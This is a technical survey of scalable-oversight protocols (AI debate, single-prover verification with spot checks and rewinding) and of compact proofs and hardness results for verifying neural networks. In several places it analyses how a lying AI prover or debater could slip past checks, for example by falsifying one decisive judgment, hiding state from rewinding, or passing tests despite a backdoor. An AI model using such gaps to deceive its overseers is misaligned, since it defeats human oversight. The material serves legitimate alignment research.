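Alice now has to show that one of Bob's estimates is wrong. If she picks a range and says that 1% is too high, she is right 99 times out of 100 and gains 0.01 each time. Once in 100 tries, the factor is in that range and she loses 0.99. On average she gains

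$$0.99 \times 0.01 - 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.$$

Saying that 1% is too low doesn't help either. To profit, she would have to know something about the factor's location that Bob doesn't.

In the general proof, Bob starts with any estimates and looks for a test, built from Alice's own strategy, that shows they are wrong in a predictable direction. If he finds one, he corrects them. Each correction brings the estimates closer to the truth, so only a limited number of corrections are possible. Once no such test remains, Alice can distinguish Bob's estimates from the truth by at most a small margin, on average over the questions. Bob can still be wrong about a sub-claim, but only in ways that Alice can't exploit.

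Bob's strategy consists of these corrections, so the proof also limits his work. For q sub-claims per split, d levels and questions of n bits, he needs at most about

$$\frac{q \cdot 2^{2q} \cdot n \cdot d^2}{\eta^2}$$

calls to Alice's strategy, where η is the extra reward that a lying Alice might still collect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as comparable to Alice's effort, because q is a constant that doesn't grow with n. But for ten sub-claims, five levels, 1,000-bit questions and η = 1/4,096, the formula gives about 4 × 10^18 calls. With 99 sub-claims, the factor 2^(2q) alone is about 4 × 10^59. These are upper bounds, and Bob may need far fewer calls in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

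Finding Bob's strategy is an even bigger problem. The procedure in the proof needs the true answers to determine which way to correct an estimate, and obtaining them takes exponential computation. The appendix states that nobody can run this procedure. The theorem therefore proves that a suitable Bob exists and limits his size, but it provides no feasible way to find him. As with bounded optimality, the designer must do part of the infeasible work instead of the agent.

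The result about incentives concerns *Stackelberg equilibria*, in which one player, the leader, commits to the strategy that earns it the highest reward once the other player has chosen a best response. Alice has to be the leader because the proof constructs Bob's strategy by playing Alice against herself, which is possible only once her strategy is fixed. In every approximate equilibrium of this kind, Alice answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly, provided that the true answers have suitable arguments. The result doesn't show that training reaches such an equilibrium. Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* was the first to test this end to end with reinforcement learning.

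### Why honest arguments have to be stable

The protocol also has to protect an honest Alice from a dishonest Bob. Suppose a true claim depends on 100 true sub-claims. Bob can say that exactly one of them is false and give each a 99% chance of being true. He has then rejected the main claim completely, but each of his estimates is off by only one percentage point, so Alice gains very little by challenging any one of them.

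The rules protect Alice in two ways. First, the possible rewards grow each round. If Bob lies about the main claim, he must either return to the truth or contradict the human judge at the end, and Alice then gains more than she lost in all the earlier rounds. Second, her argument must be *stable*, meaning that if each of Bob's estimates for the sub-claims is off by at most ε, the probability of the main claim is off by at most ρε. Here ρ measures how easily errors in a few sub-claims overturn the main claim. When ρ is low, Bob can tell a large lie about the main claim only by also telling a noticeable one about some sub-claim.

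Alice must also know the right answer to every sub-claim in her argument. If she does and the argument is stable, her expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) whatever Bob does. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that minimum is only 1/4,096, which is why η has to be so small.

An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error and are now co-authors of the July 2026 version. The original definition limited Bob's errors in *conditional* probabilities, the chance that a sub-claim is true given the results for the earlier ones. The new one limits his errors in *marginal* probabilities, the overall chance that each sub-claim is true.

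The difference matters because Bob can claim that many sub-claims fail together. Suppose the main claim is true if most of 99 sub-claims are, and 66 of them are true. To overturn it, Bob needs 17 of the 66 to be false. If he can lower each conditional probability by at most 10 percentage points, the chance that 17 are false is only about one in 5,000. But if the limit applies to marginal probabilities, he can claim a 39% chance that 17 of the 66, picked at random, are all false. Each of the 66 is then false with probability 39% × 17/66, or 10%, which is within the limit. An argument that looked almost perfectly stable under the old definition can therefore, under the new one, have an error in its main claim nearly four times as large as in any sub-claim.

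### Sampling in proportion to sensitivity

In the corrected version, ρ turned out to be a known quantity called *fractional block sensitivity*. In October, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) used it to design a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again splits her claim into sub-claims, but this time she also says whether each one is true. Bob either shows that the argument is too sensitive, which makes Alice lose immediately, or picks a sub-claim at random for the next round. He doesn't need to know which of her answers are wrong.

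To decide how likely he is to pick each sub-claim, Bob gives sub-claim i a weight t_i of at least zero. Let a *sensitive block* be any set of sub-claims that would overturn the main claim if Alice's answers on all of them were reversed. The weights in each sensitive block have to add up to at least 1, and ρ is the smallest total that makes this possible:

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \text{ for every sensitive block } B.$$

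Bob picks sub-claim i, which has weight t_i, with probability t_i/ρ. If Alice is lying about the main claim, correcting all her wrong answers would overturn it, so those answers form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. If he does, the debate continues with another false claim. After d rounds, the human judge sees a false claim and Alice loses with probability at least ρ^(−d).

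Li and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that is true if most published papers support it. If Alice says 66 of 99 papers do and she is lying about the majority, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. Checking one of the 66 at random catches a false answer about a quarter of the time. But if she says only 50 of the 99 support it, a single wrong answer overturns the claim. Each of the 50 then needs a weight of 1, and ρ is 50.

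Suppose each paper's reliability depends in turn on 99 sub-claims, each of those on 99 more, and so on for five levels. The full tree then has 99^5, or about 9.5 billion, paths from top to bottom. The table shows how many debates it takes to catch a lie if the argument has the same form at every level.

| Alice's argument | ρ | ρ^5 | Debates for a 99% chance of catching a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 sub-claims are true, and most have to be | 4 | 1,024 | 4,700 |
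| 50 of 99 are true, and most have to be | 50 | 3.1 × 10^8 | 1.4 × 10^9 |
| All 99 are true, and all have to be | 99 | 9.5 × 10^9 | 4.4 × 10^10 |

Each debate ends with one human judgment. If each judgment takes a minute, the debates in the first row take about two working weeks and those in the second take about 2,700 years without a break. In the last row, random sampling is worse than checking every path once. In general, ρ^d·log n debates are enough, up to a constant factor, to make the chance of missing a lie very small.

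The doubly efficient protocol would need only one human judgment for the same tree, but the debaters would have to work through all 9.5 × 10^9 paths. The new protocol needs less computation but more human judgments. In principle, Bob could predict most of the judge's answers himself and call on the judge only when he finds a lie.

An honest Alice answers 99 sub-claims on each of five levels, or 495 per debate, which is feasible only if she has a fast way to answer each one. A sub-claim at the top level rests on 99^4, or about 96 million, judgments at the bottom. The protocol lets her defend an answer but doesn't help her find it, so she has to know the answer without going through those judgments.

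Bob's work is easy when the rule is a majority vote, because the sub-claims are interchangeable. With a more complicated rule, the definition of ρ could involve up to 2^99 sensitive blocks, too many to list. Li and colleagues assume a simple rule that both sides agree on in advance.

The equilibrium is also stronger because it is a *dominant-strategy equilibrium*, in which each player has a strategy that is best whatever the other does. An honest Alice with a stable argument wins every debate, however Bob plays. If she lies, Bob will almost certainly catch her over enough debates by following the sampling rule, without adapting to her strategy. The guarantee holds for each question, whereas prover-estimator debate is reliable only on average. Bob's strategy follows from the structure of the argument, so nobody has to search for it using true answers, which aren't available.

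### A limit for black-box judges

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better as long as human judgment is a black box. This holds even if Bob and the judge work together, see the whole tree and talk to Alice as much as they like. If every split in a tree with d levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the questions at the bottom are all different, then m queries about human judgment give Bob and the judge an advantage of at most m·ρ^(−d) in telling a true claim from a false one. To be right 99% of the time, they need at least 0.98 × ρ^d queries. For ρ = 4 and five levels, that is about 1,000, compared with the protocol's 4,700.

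The proof uses two hypothetical people whose judgments differ only on some set of questions at the bottom of the tree. The set is large enough to change the answer at the top, but Bob and the judge are unlikely to ask about any question in it. If they don't, they can't tell the two people apart, so they can't know which answer is right. A sensitive argument has many such sets, and a small number of queries can't cover them all.

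The limit counts Bob's predictions of human answers as well as the judge's real ones, so it doesn't contradict the doubly efficient protocol, where the judge answers one question but Bob predicts billions. The limit also applies to each particular argument, so it doesn't depend on a few contrived cases, and faster computers don't change it.

To get around this obstacle, a protocol would need some information about human judgment beyond the answers to individual questions. Sumcheck relies on such information about a formula, but nobody has it about a person. Li and colleagues suggest that a weaker assumption about the judge might be enough, or that Bob could exploit the limits of Alice's computation, but they don't have a protocol based on either idea.

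### True claims without a stable argument

Both protocols based on stability reject some correct arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a safe mistake, because their protocol can't distinguish true from false claims when the argument is unstable. Alice needs only one stable argument, so she has a reason to look for one even if all the obvious ones are unstable.

The restriction makes sense for evidence that people have to interpret. If a judge is right about each paper 99% of the time, the judge has only about a 61% chance of being right about all 50 papers in a 50-to-49 majority. Few people would rely on such a narrow result, even if the debate were perfect. Researchers who combine many studies often check for the same weakness by leaving out one study at a time to see if the conclusion changes.

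It makes less sense for arguments in which every step is necessary. A mathematical proof with 1,000 steps has ρ = 1,000, however certain each step is. This doesn't matter much for formal proofs, since a program can check every step without a debate. The difficult cases are long arguments in which every step is necessary and only a person can judge the steps. The honest physics arguments were partly like this, and Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no argument that is short or robust enough.

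Claims about safety are often of this kind. "This contract contains no loophole" is true only if every clause is fine, so splitting it by clause gives the highest possible sensitivity. For software, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice could provide many tests, which together make it likely that the code works even if no single test is conclusive. That argument is stable, but it supports a weaker claim. Code with a hidden backdoor that only one unusual input activates could pass nearly all of those tests.

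They also propose a more general way to make arguments stable by supporting each human judgment with several independent pieces of evidence. If 15 independent witnesses are each right 90% of the time, the majority is wrong only about once in 30,000 cases. But if they all read the same mistaken report, they will all be wrong. The judge has to know that the evidence is independent, and asking more questions of the same kind can't establish this.

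Independent evidence also seems to help less under the corrected definition, because Bob may still claim that all the pieces fail at once. Suppose an argument needs ten conclusions to be true, and each conclusion holds if a majority of its 15 pieces of evidence support it, as all 15 do. Bob can overturn the argument by rejecting any eight pieces behind one conclusion, so the argument's sensitivity is 10 × 15/8, or about 19. Without the extra evidence, it would be 10.

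Rejecting correct arguments is therefore acceptable when doing nothing is safe, for example when people can keep their current software instead of adopting a change an AI system proposes. It is a more serious problem when people have to act either way, because a true claim and its opposite may both lack a stable argument. A rejection then shows only that Alice had no such argument, and is not evidence that her claim is false.

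Honest debaters can still use some fragile steps. The proof for the October protocol works equally well with a different limit at each level, and the number of debates needed is proportional to the product of the limits. If four levels have ρ = 4 and in the fifth all 99 sub-claims have to be true, the product is 25,344, and a 99% chance of catching a lie takes about 117,000 debates. That is a lot but feasible, especially if Bob can predict most of the judgments. With two fragile levels the number rises to about 2.9 million, and with all five fragile it is back at 4.4 × 10^10.

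## Proofs from one efficient prover

Debate works only if at least one of the two AI systems argues for the truth and can expose the other's lies. Developers may not have such a system, especially if both debaters come from the same training process. Sumcheck needs only one prover, but it can require 2^100 steps of honest work. Other single-prover protocols keep the honest prover's work feasible for any calculation that a computer can carry out in practice, but they are harder to use when some steps depend on human judgment.

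### Checking a circuit layer by layer

Suppose a client pays a server to run a large calculation and wants to check the result without repeating it. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum first presented a protocol for this in 2008 and describe it in *Delegating Computation* (2017). Its prover runs in polynomial time, so they call it a "muggle", after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books.

The protocol treats the calculation as a circuit with layers of gates, from the output down to the input. As *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) explains, a wrong value in one layer means that some value feeding into it from the next layer is also wrong. A false claim about the output therefore requires a false claim about every layer down to the input, which the client knows.

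The client can't tell which gates are wrong, so it checks a whole layer at once. It uses a polynomial V_i whose value at g is the output of gate g in layer i, but which also has values at points that don't correspond to any gate. If every gate adds or multiplies two numbers, then

$$V_i(g) = \sum_{a,b} \Big[\text{add}_i(g,a,b)\,\big(V_{i+1}(a) + V_{i+1}(b)\big) + \text{mult}_i(g,a,b)\,V_{i+1}(a)\,V_{i+1}(b)\Big],$$

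where add_i(g, a, b) is 1 if gate g adds the outputs of gates a and b, and 0 otherwise. The factor mult_i does the same for multiplication. Since the right-hand side is a sum, the client can use sumcheck to turn a claim about one layer into a claim about a random point in the next. After the last layer, the claim is about the input, and the client can check it alone.

Only one pair (a, b) per gate contributes to the sum, so the server has about as many terms to add as the layer has gates, and it has already evaluated those gates. For a circuit with S gates, D layers and n input bits, the costs are

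$$\text{prover: polynomial in } S, \qquad \text{verifier: } O\big(n + D \cdot \text{polylog}(S)\big),$$

where polylog(S) is some power of log S. Take a trillion gates in 1,000 layers, with a million input bits. If the power is 2 and the hidden constant is 1, the client needs about 2.6 million steps to check a trillion.

The saving depends on the circuit being shallow. If each of the trillion gates had to wait for the one before it, there would be a trillion layers, and checking would take longer than repeating the calculation. Multiplying large matrices takes a shallow circuit, but simulating the weather minute by minute takes a deep one. The circuit also needs a regular structure that a short program can describe, because the client has no time to read a list of a trillion gates.

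### Soundness against feasible provers only

The layer protocol has *statistical soundness*, which means a false claim almost always fails even if the prover has unlimited computation. *Computational soundness* is weaker because it covers only provers with a feasible amount of computation. Cryptographers call a protocol with only computational soundness an argument instead of a proof.

*Succinct arguments*, which date back to Joe Kilian's 1992 work, use the weaker notion so that checking takes very little computation. The prover writes a long proof in a format where any error affects many places, and sends the verifier a short fingerprint of it, computed with a cryptographic hash function. The verifier then asks to see a few random places in the proof and checks them against the fingerprint. To alter the proof after hearing the questions, a cheater would need two texts with the same fingerprint.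 If the fingerprint has 256 bits, finding such a pair by brute force takes about 2^128 attempts.

Here the verifier is protected because fooling it would require an infeasible search. The depth of the circuit no longer matters either, and blockchains already use arguments of this kind. But when the prover is an AI system, computational soundness depends on an assumption about what that system can't do. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) question whether relying on such assumptions is prudent now that AI is increasing scrutiny of them. They mention a proposed subexponential algorithm for the elliptic-curve problem behind many digital signatures. The algorithm depends on the AI-discovered results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It wouldn't break hash functions, but their security is also unproven.

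### One answer can decide everything

Both methods need a complete description of every gate, which doesn't exist if some gates stand for questions to a person. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) prove in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that no protocol can get around this in general. For any t, there are computations that put about t questions to a random oracle and that no verifier can check by asking far fewer than t. This holds even if the verifier can interact with the prover for many rounds, and even if soundness is only computational.

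Their hard case is again parity, where the claim is that an odd number of answers are yes. A cheater runs the honest prover's program but reverses one answer, chosen at random. The resulting proof would be flawless if that answer really were different. The verifier can notice only by asking that question, so if it asks q of the t questions, it catches the cheater with probability at most q/t. If it asks 1,000 of 100,000 questions, that is at most 1%. Cryptography doesn't help, because the cheater does hardly more work than an honest prover.

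Chang and colleagues had already used parity against single-prover protocols, but with more questions than any feasible prover could ask. The new theorem applies even when the honest prover's work is easy.

Human answers aren't random, so a protocol might still work if it exploits some regularity in them. It might also work if no small set of answers can decide the result. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) constructs protocols for one case of each kind.

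### Spot checks on a robust computation

A computation is *ε-robust* if changing up to a fraction ε of the answers never changes its result. For example, suppose teachers could mark 100,000 exam responses as right or wrong, half from pupils taught by method A and half from pupils taught by method B. If one method leads by more than 1,000 correct responses, changing 1,000 marks can't reverse the order, so the comparison is robust with ε = 0.01.

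To support its claim about which method did better, an AI system predicts all 100,000 marks, records them and sends the verifier a fingerprint of the record. It then uses a succinct argument to prove that it knows a record with this fingerprint and that the computation gives the claimed result on the recorded marks. The verifier picks 2/ε random entries, and a teacher marks those answers. If any of the teacher's marks differs from the record, the verifier rejects the claim.

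If the claim is false, more than 1% of the recorded marks must be wrong. The chance that all 200 spot checks miss them is at most

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon} = 0.99^{200} \approx 13\%.$$

With 459 checks, it falls to 1%. At a minute per answer, this takes about a working day, while marking everything would take 42 working weeks. 100 million exam answers would need the same number of checks.

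Chen and colleagues also have two versions that don't need cryptography. In these, the verifier reads a few entries of the record and can reliably reject any record that is far from every valid one. This is harder if later questions depend on earlier answers, because the prover could then adapt the record to the verifier's questions. To prevent this, the prover must first send a checksum for each level of follow-up questions. In the table, the probability of error is 2^(−σ), d is the number of levels, and the second row omits logarithmic factors.

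| Computation | Soundness | Verifier's questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions fixed in advance | statistical | O(σ/ε) |
| Robust, with d levels of questions | statistical | about σd/ε |
| Robust, with any follow-up questions | computational | O(1/ε) |
| Any, if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial | computational | 1 |

The statistical versions save the teachers' time but not necessarily the computer's. With ℓ questions in a circuit of depth D, the verifier's running time includes a term of about εℓD. At ε = 0.01 and D = 100, this term alone is about one step per question. That is acceptable if computer time is plentiful and the teachers' time is the bottleneck.

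As in doubly efficient debate, small prediction errors can make an honest prover fail. If the prover mispredicts 0.1% of the marks, its conclusion is still right, but it fails at least one of 459 checks 37% of the time. A more tolerant verifier could ask 1,000 questions and allow up to four mismatches. It would reject this prover about 0.4% of the time and accept a false claim at most 3% of the time. Disagreement between teachers is a bigger problem, because the theorems treat the oracle as a fixed function. If two teachers give different marks to 5% of the answers, no one should rely on the check unless the conclusion would still hold with considerably more than 5% of the marks wrong.

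### Rewinding the prover

An AI system is software, so the verifier may be able to save the system's state and restore it later. Guan and colleagues use this in place of the fingerprint. The verifier asks for one entry of the record, restores the system to the moment before the question, and asks for another. Since the system has no memory of the first question, it can't adapt its second answer to it. The protocol still needs only O(1/ε) questions and is sound against provers with unlimited computation. But it fails if the system can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore.

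The test of the protocol used an image classifier as the oracle. The classifier sees six pixels of a handwritten digit and guesses the digit, and the computation takes a majority vote over up to 2^26 (about 67 million) such views. The verifier asked a median of about 76 questions, with a chance of error below 2^(−40). The prover took about 60 times as long as evaluating the vote directly. The test looked up the classifier's answers in a table, and this overhead would matter less if each answer required running a real model.

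This is good evidence that the protocol runs as designed, but weak evidence that oversight tasks are robust enough for it. Guan and colleagues used only images for which the vote was robust with ε of at least 1/8, and the median ε was about 0.3. They point out that the verifier could have estimated such a clear majority without a prover, from about as many random views.

The prover is more useful when the result is closer. If method A is only two percentage points ahead in the exam example, the teachers would have to mark about 13,500 answers to establish this with 99% confidence by sampling alone, instead of 459 with the prover. In general, sampling needs on the order of 1/ε² answers to settle a vote, while checking a prover's record needs about 1/ε. Sampling also doesn't work directly for computations that choose later questions based on earlier answers.

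### Signed answers

Spot checks work only if the prover can't predict them. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, turn the robust case into a proof that the prover can send in a single message and update as the computation continues. The verifier uses a secret key to determine which answers to check. If the check were public and deterministic, a cheater could work out which answers are safe to falsify. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that such a check can't work with short public parameters and few questions, even for a simple majority vote.

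If the oracle digitally signs every answer, anyone can check the proof without querying the oracle. The prover only has to show that it has a valid signature for each answer it used. This works even if a single answer decides the result. A database operator could easily sign millions of answers, but a person would have to make all 100,000 judgments before signing them, which is the work that oversight is supposed to avoid.

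### A low-degree oracle

The last row of the table doesn't require robustness. It assumes that the oracle's answers are the values of a polynomial O of low degree, which the verifier can also query at points that don't correspond to any real question. The prover constructs a polynomial G that passes through all the questions and a polynomial F that passes through all the answers. It commits to both and proves that the computation gives the claimed result with these questions and answers. The verifier picks a random point u and checks a single equation:

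$$F(u) = O(G(u)).$$

If any answer in F is wrong, the two sides are different polynomials and can agree at only a few points, as in sumcheck. For a circuit with a billion gates, an oracle of degree 1,000 and 2^128 possible points, the chance of picking a point where they agree is at most about 3 × 10^(−27).

Chen and colleagues suggest using the method for databases such as the web, because any table of 0s and 1s extends to a low-degree polynomial. Someone trustworthy still has to evaluate that polynomial at u, which in general means reading the whole table. No such table exists for human judgment, so the method has the same problem as sumcheck. Chen and colleagues hope to extend it to oracles that a simple machine learning model can learn, but this remains an open problem.

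### Which human judgments qualify

These protocols replace debate's assumption about AI systems with an assumption about the task. They do not need an honest opponent, and a lying prover fails whatever its motives. But the verifier needs an explicit computation that leads from small questions to the result. If nobody can say how the answer to a hard question depends on simpler judgments, the verifier has nothing to check. Chen and colleagues also leave this case open.

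Checking a single prover also takes more human judgments than debate does. Doubly efficient debate settles the exam comparison with one mark, because an honest opponent finds the wrong entry. The difference grows when judgments build on each other. In the tree with five levels of 99 sub-claims, if two thirds of the sub-claims at every level support the correct conclusion, a liar has to falsify only 17^5 of the 99^5 judgments at the bottom, or 0.015%. Catching the lie with 99% probability takes about 31,000 spot checks, compared with 4,700 for the sampling debate. The prover would also have to work through all 9.5 billion judgments.

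Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a conclusion that depends on one mistake isn't very meaningful. The argument is convincing for surveys, average ratings and comparisons like the one between teaching methods. But their own opening example is a legal contract in which every passage must be correct. If only one answer in 100,000 reveals a fatal clause, a liar has to change only that answer, and 459 spot checks will catch the change about one time in 200.

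They suggest adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. As in debate, this doesn't help if the conclusion depends on every judgment. With 15 people per question about the contract, the liar has to falsify eight of 1.5 million answers, a smaller fraction than before.

A wrong assumption about robustness is also more dangerous here than in debate. The debate protocols based on stability reject an unstable argument even if its conclusion is true. With a single prover, an honest claim passes whether or not the computation is robust, but if the computation isn't robust, a false claim may pass too. The verifier therefore needs a reason to believe the computation is robust before trusting the proof. Counting the margin is enough to show this for a vote, but testing a complicated program by brute force is infeasible. With 100,000 questions, there are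 about 10^2430 ways to choose which 1,000 answers to change.

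## Proving how a neural network behaves on every input

Running a neural network on every possible input gives the strongest possible guarantee about its behaviour, whereas spot checks can miss one fatal answer among 100,000. For a network that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63, this takes 64^4 runs, or about 16.8 million, which is easy. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it is infeasible, because there are 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens and somebody would also have to judge each answer. A guarantee for a language model would therefore need a proof that covers all the inputs without going through them one by one.

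### Proofs that use the network's structure

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on the four-number case. They trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to output the largest of the four numbers. Each network has a single attention head, a component that sets how much weight each number gets. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of inputs.

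The researchers then used mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copies whichever number gets the most.

Each of their proofs combines a program C, which calculates a number from the weights, with a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy:

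$$\forall M: \quad C(M) \le \text{accuracy}(M).$$

The argument is short and covers every network of this type, so the length of the proof is essentially the number of steps C takes. In the brute-force proof, C runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs, which takes about 2^47 operations, or 39 hours at a billion operations per second.

A much shorter proof relies on the fact that the attention head computes a weighted average. If the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. This "cubic" proof takes a thirtieth of a second and guarantees at least 95.3% accuracy. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations and assume the worst case for whatever the approximations leave out.

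| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, worst cases of components combined naively | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, crude error bound for one minor component | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

The last two rows show how easily the guarantee from such a proof can weaken. Using the worst case for each of two components separately may combine cases that can't occur together, which halves the guarantee. The component in the last row hardly affects the network's output, but a crude bound on its error removes almost all of the guarantee.

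The cubic proof saves more computation as the input gets longer. With 20 numbers instead of four, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, or 10^28 years at a billion operations per second. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees at least 88.4% accuracy.

Even the 95.3% guarantee leaves room for wrong answers on about 790,000 inputs in the four-number task, although the networks make only about 13,000 mistakes on average. The guarantee is good enough for a statement about accuracy, but it can't be used to show that a network *never* does something, because a single catastrophic input could be among the 790,000.

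### Why errors build up

Later work extended the method to other small networks. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof runs three times faster than brute force and guarantees at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Two earlier teams had published conflicting explanations of such networks, and Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful bound from either. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations, and this may be the main use of compact proofs so far.

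The networks that find the largest number have no layers of *ReLU* units, which most transformers do have. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Consecutive matrix multiplications can be combined into a single matrix, but ReLUs between them prevent this, so every layer needs its own analysis. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) provides such an analysis for one ReLU layer in a network that adds numbers modulo 59. It finds that the layer approximates the area under a curve, with each unit contributing a rectangle. Textbook error bounds for that approximation then apply to every input, and computing them takes time proportional to the number of weights.

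Larger models have many layers, and small errors can grow from one to the next. *BlockCert* (2025) gives a formula for this. Suppose a simplified version of each block of a network is off by at most ε_i, and block j can magnify a difference in its input by at most a factor L_j. The simplified network as a whole is then off by at most

$$\sum_{i} \varepsilon_i \prod_{j > i} L_j.$$

If 32 blocks each have an error of 0.001 and no block magnifies differences, the total error is at most 0.032. If each block can double differences, the bound is about 4.3 million. The actual error may still be tiny, because the worst cases rarely occur together, but a proof has to show why they can't. *BlockCert* applies the formula to TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights, using errors measured on recorded prompts. It doesn't guarantee a bound for all inputs, because nobody can currently prove that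 the blocks of a real transformer don't magnify differences.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why errors fail to accumulate. If so, better tools for writing proofs won't be enough. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) supports this concern. It derives each network's proof from a crosscoder, a second network that breaks down the first network's internal activity into simpler features, so nobody has to write a new proof by hand. But on a story-writing model with 33 million weights, the resulting bounds are informative only within single layers. For the whole model, the error terms are so large that the bound is meaningless.

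### Networks that encode hard problems

Some networks probably have no feasible proof. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to determine whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a simple property. This means the problem is in NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP.

One can see why by turning a SAT formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1. For every variable, the network computes |2x − 1| with two ReLUs, which equals 1 only if x is exactly 0 or 1. For a clause such as "a or b or not c", it computes

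$$1 - \text{ReLU}\big(1 - a - b - (1 - c)\big),$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 if the clause is true. The output is the sum of all these values. With 100 variables and 430 clauses, the network has only 630 ReLUs, and its output can reach 530 if and only if the formula has a solution. Anyone who could quickly prove "the output always stays below 530" whenever it is true could quickly recognise formulas without solutions.

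Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a harder case. For a simplified type of transformer in which each attention head attends to exactly one position, verifying even simple properties is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. Verification therefore provably takes more than polynomial time, even if P equals NP.

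Several papers use hardness results to argue that nobody can certify alignment, roughly the property that an AI system acts as people intend. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that verifying safety is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-completeness for claims that no bad input exists. Yao assumes that the system's architecture can implement any yes/no rule on a large set of inputs, and that a safe system must avoid catastrophe on every input. But the network a developer trains need not encode a hard formula, even if its architecture could. Yao also argues that safe systems make up a vanishing share of all possible systems. That rarity alone doesn't show that safe systems are hard to build, because programs that sort lists correctly are also a vanishing share of all possible programs, and programmers routinely write them.

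*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) relies instead on undecidability. By Rice's theorem, no program can determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The paper extends this to systems that rewrite themselves, where no algorithm can always determine whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. But Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a single fixed, finite system is decidable. A language model with a limited prompt length and finite precision is such a system, so the obstacle there is running time. Developers could also reject every change that comes without a proof of safety. They would lose some safe changes, but they wouldn't have to solve the undecidable problem.

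### A trilemma for certifying alignment

The clearest argument of this kind is in Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*. It concludes that no verification procedure can have all three of the following properties:

- soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system;
- completeness: it certifies every aligned system;
- tractability: it runs in polynomial time.

A verification procedure can have any two of soundness, completeness and speed. An exhaustive solver is sound and complete but slow. A procedure that certifies every system is fast and complete but not sound. One that certifies only the systems it can easily prove aligned is fast and sound but incomplete, because it rejects some aligned systems.

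Agarwal gives two independent reasons. The first is that verification is computationally hard, since verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete and Rice's theorem applies. The second is that a fast verifier can examine only finitely many inputs, and a misaligned system could behave exactly like an aligned one on those inputs. The paper's example is a system that outputs 1 if a number x between 0 and 1 is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a verifier that tests no inputs in that range can't distinguish them.

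The second reason doesn't hold up as stated. By the paper's definition, the verifier receives the system itself, so it can read θ and compare it with 0.05. Even a verifier that can only run the system could test x = 0.05, which settles every case except θ = 0.05. The argument works only if the verifier treats the system as a black box. Outsiders who can only send prompts to a model do face this limitation, since a million tests can't rule out a single dangerous prompt among 10^5000. But the cubic proof for 20 numbers uses the weights, which is how it covers about 10^36 inputs in under two minutes.

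The paper also assumes that no finite set of inputs can settle whether a system is aligned. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves otherwise for transformers with fixed numerical precision. If two of them agree on all texts up to a certain length, they agree on all longer texts too. Testing every text up to that length is therefore enough in principle, but it is still infeasible, because if the length were 1,000 tokens, there would again be 10^5000 texts to try.

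The trilemma itself survives, because the first reason is enough. If P differs from NP, no fast procedure gives the right verdict on every ReLU network. The question is how much this matters to a developer who gets to choose the network:

$$\text{Hardness:} \quad \forall V \;\; \exists f: \; \text{the fast verifier } V \text{ fails on network } f.$$

$$\text{What a developer needs:} \quad \exists V \;\; \exists f: \; V \text{ certifies } f, \text{ and } f \text{ is useful}.$$

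Both statements can be true, because a developer can give up completeness and discard any network that the verifier doesn't certify, even if some of them were fine. Großmann, who is pessimistic about alignment in general, likewise notes that worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

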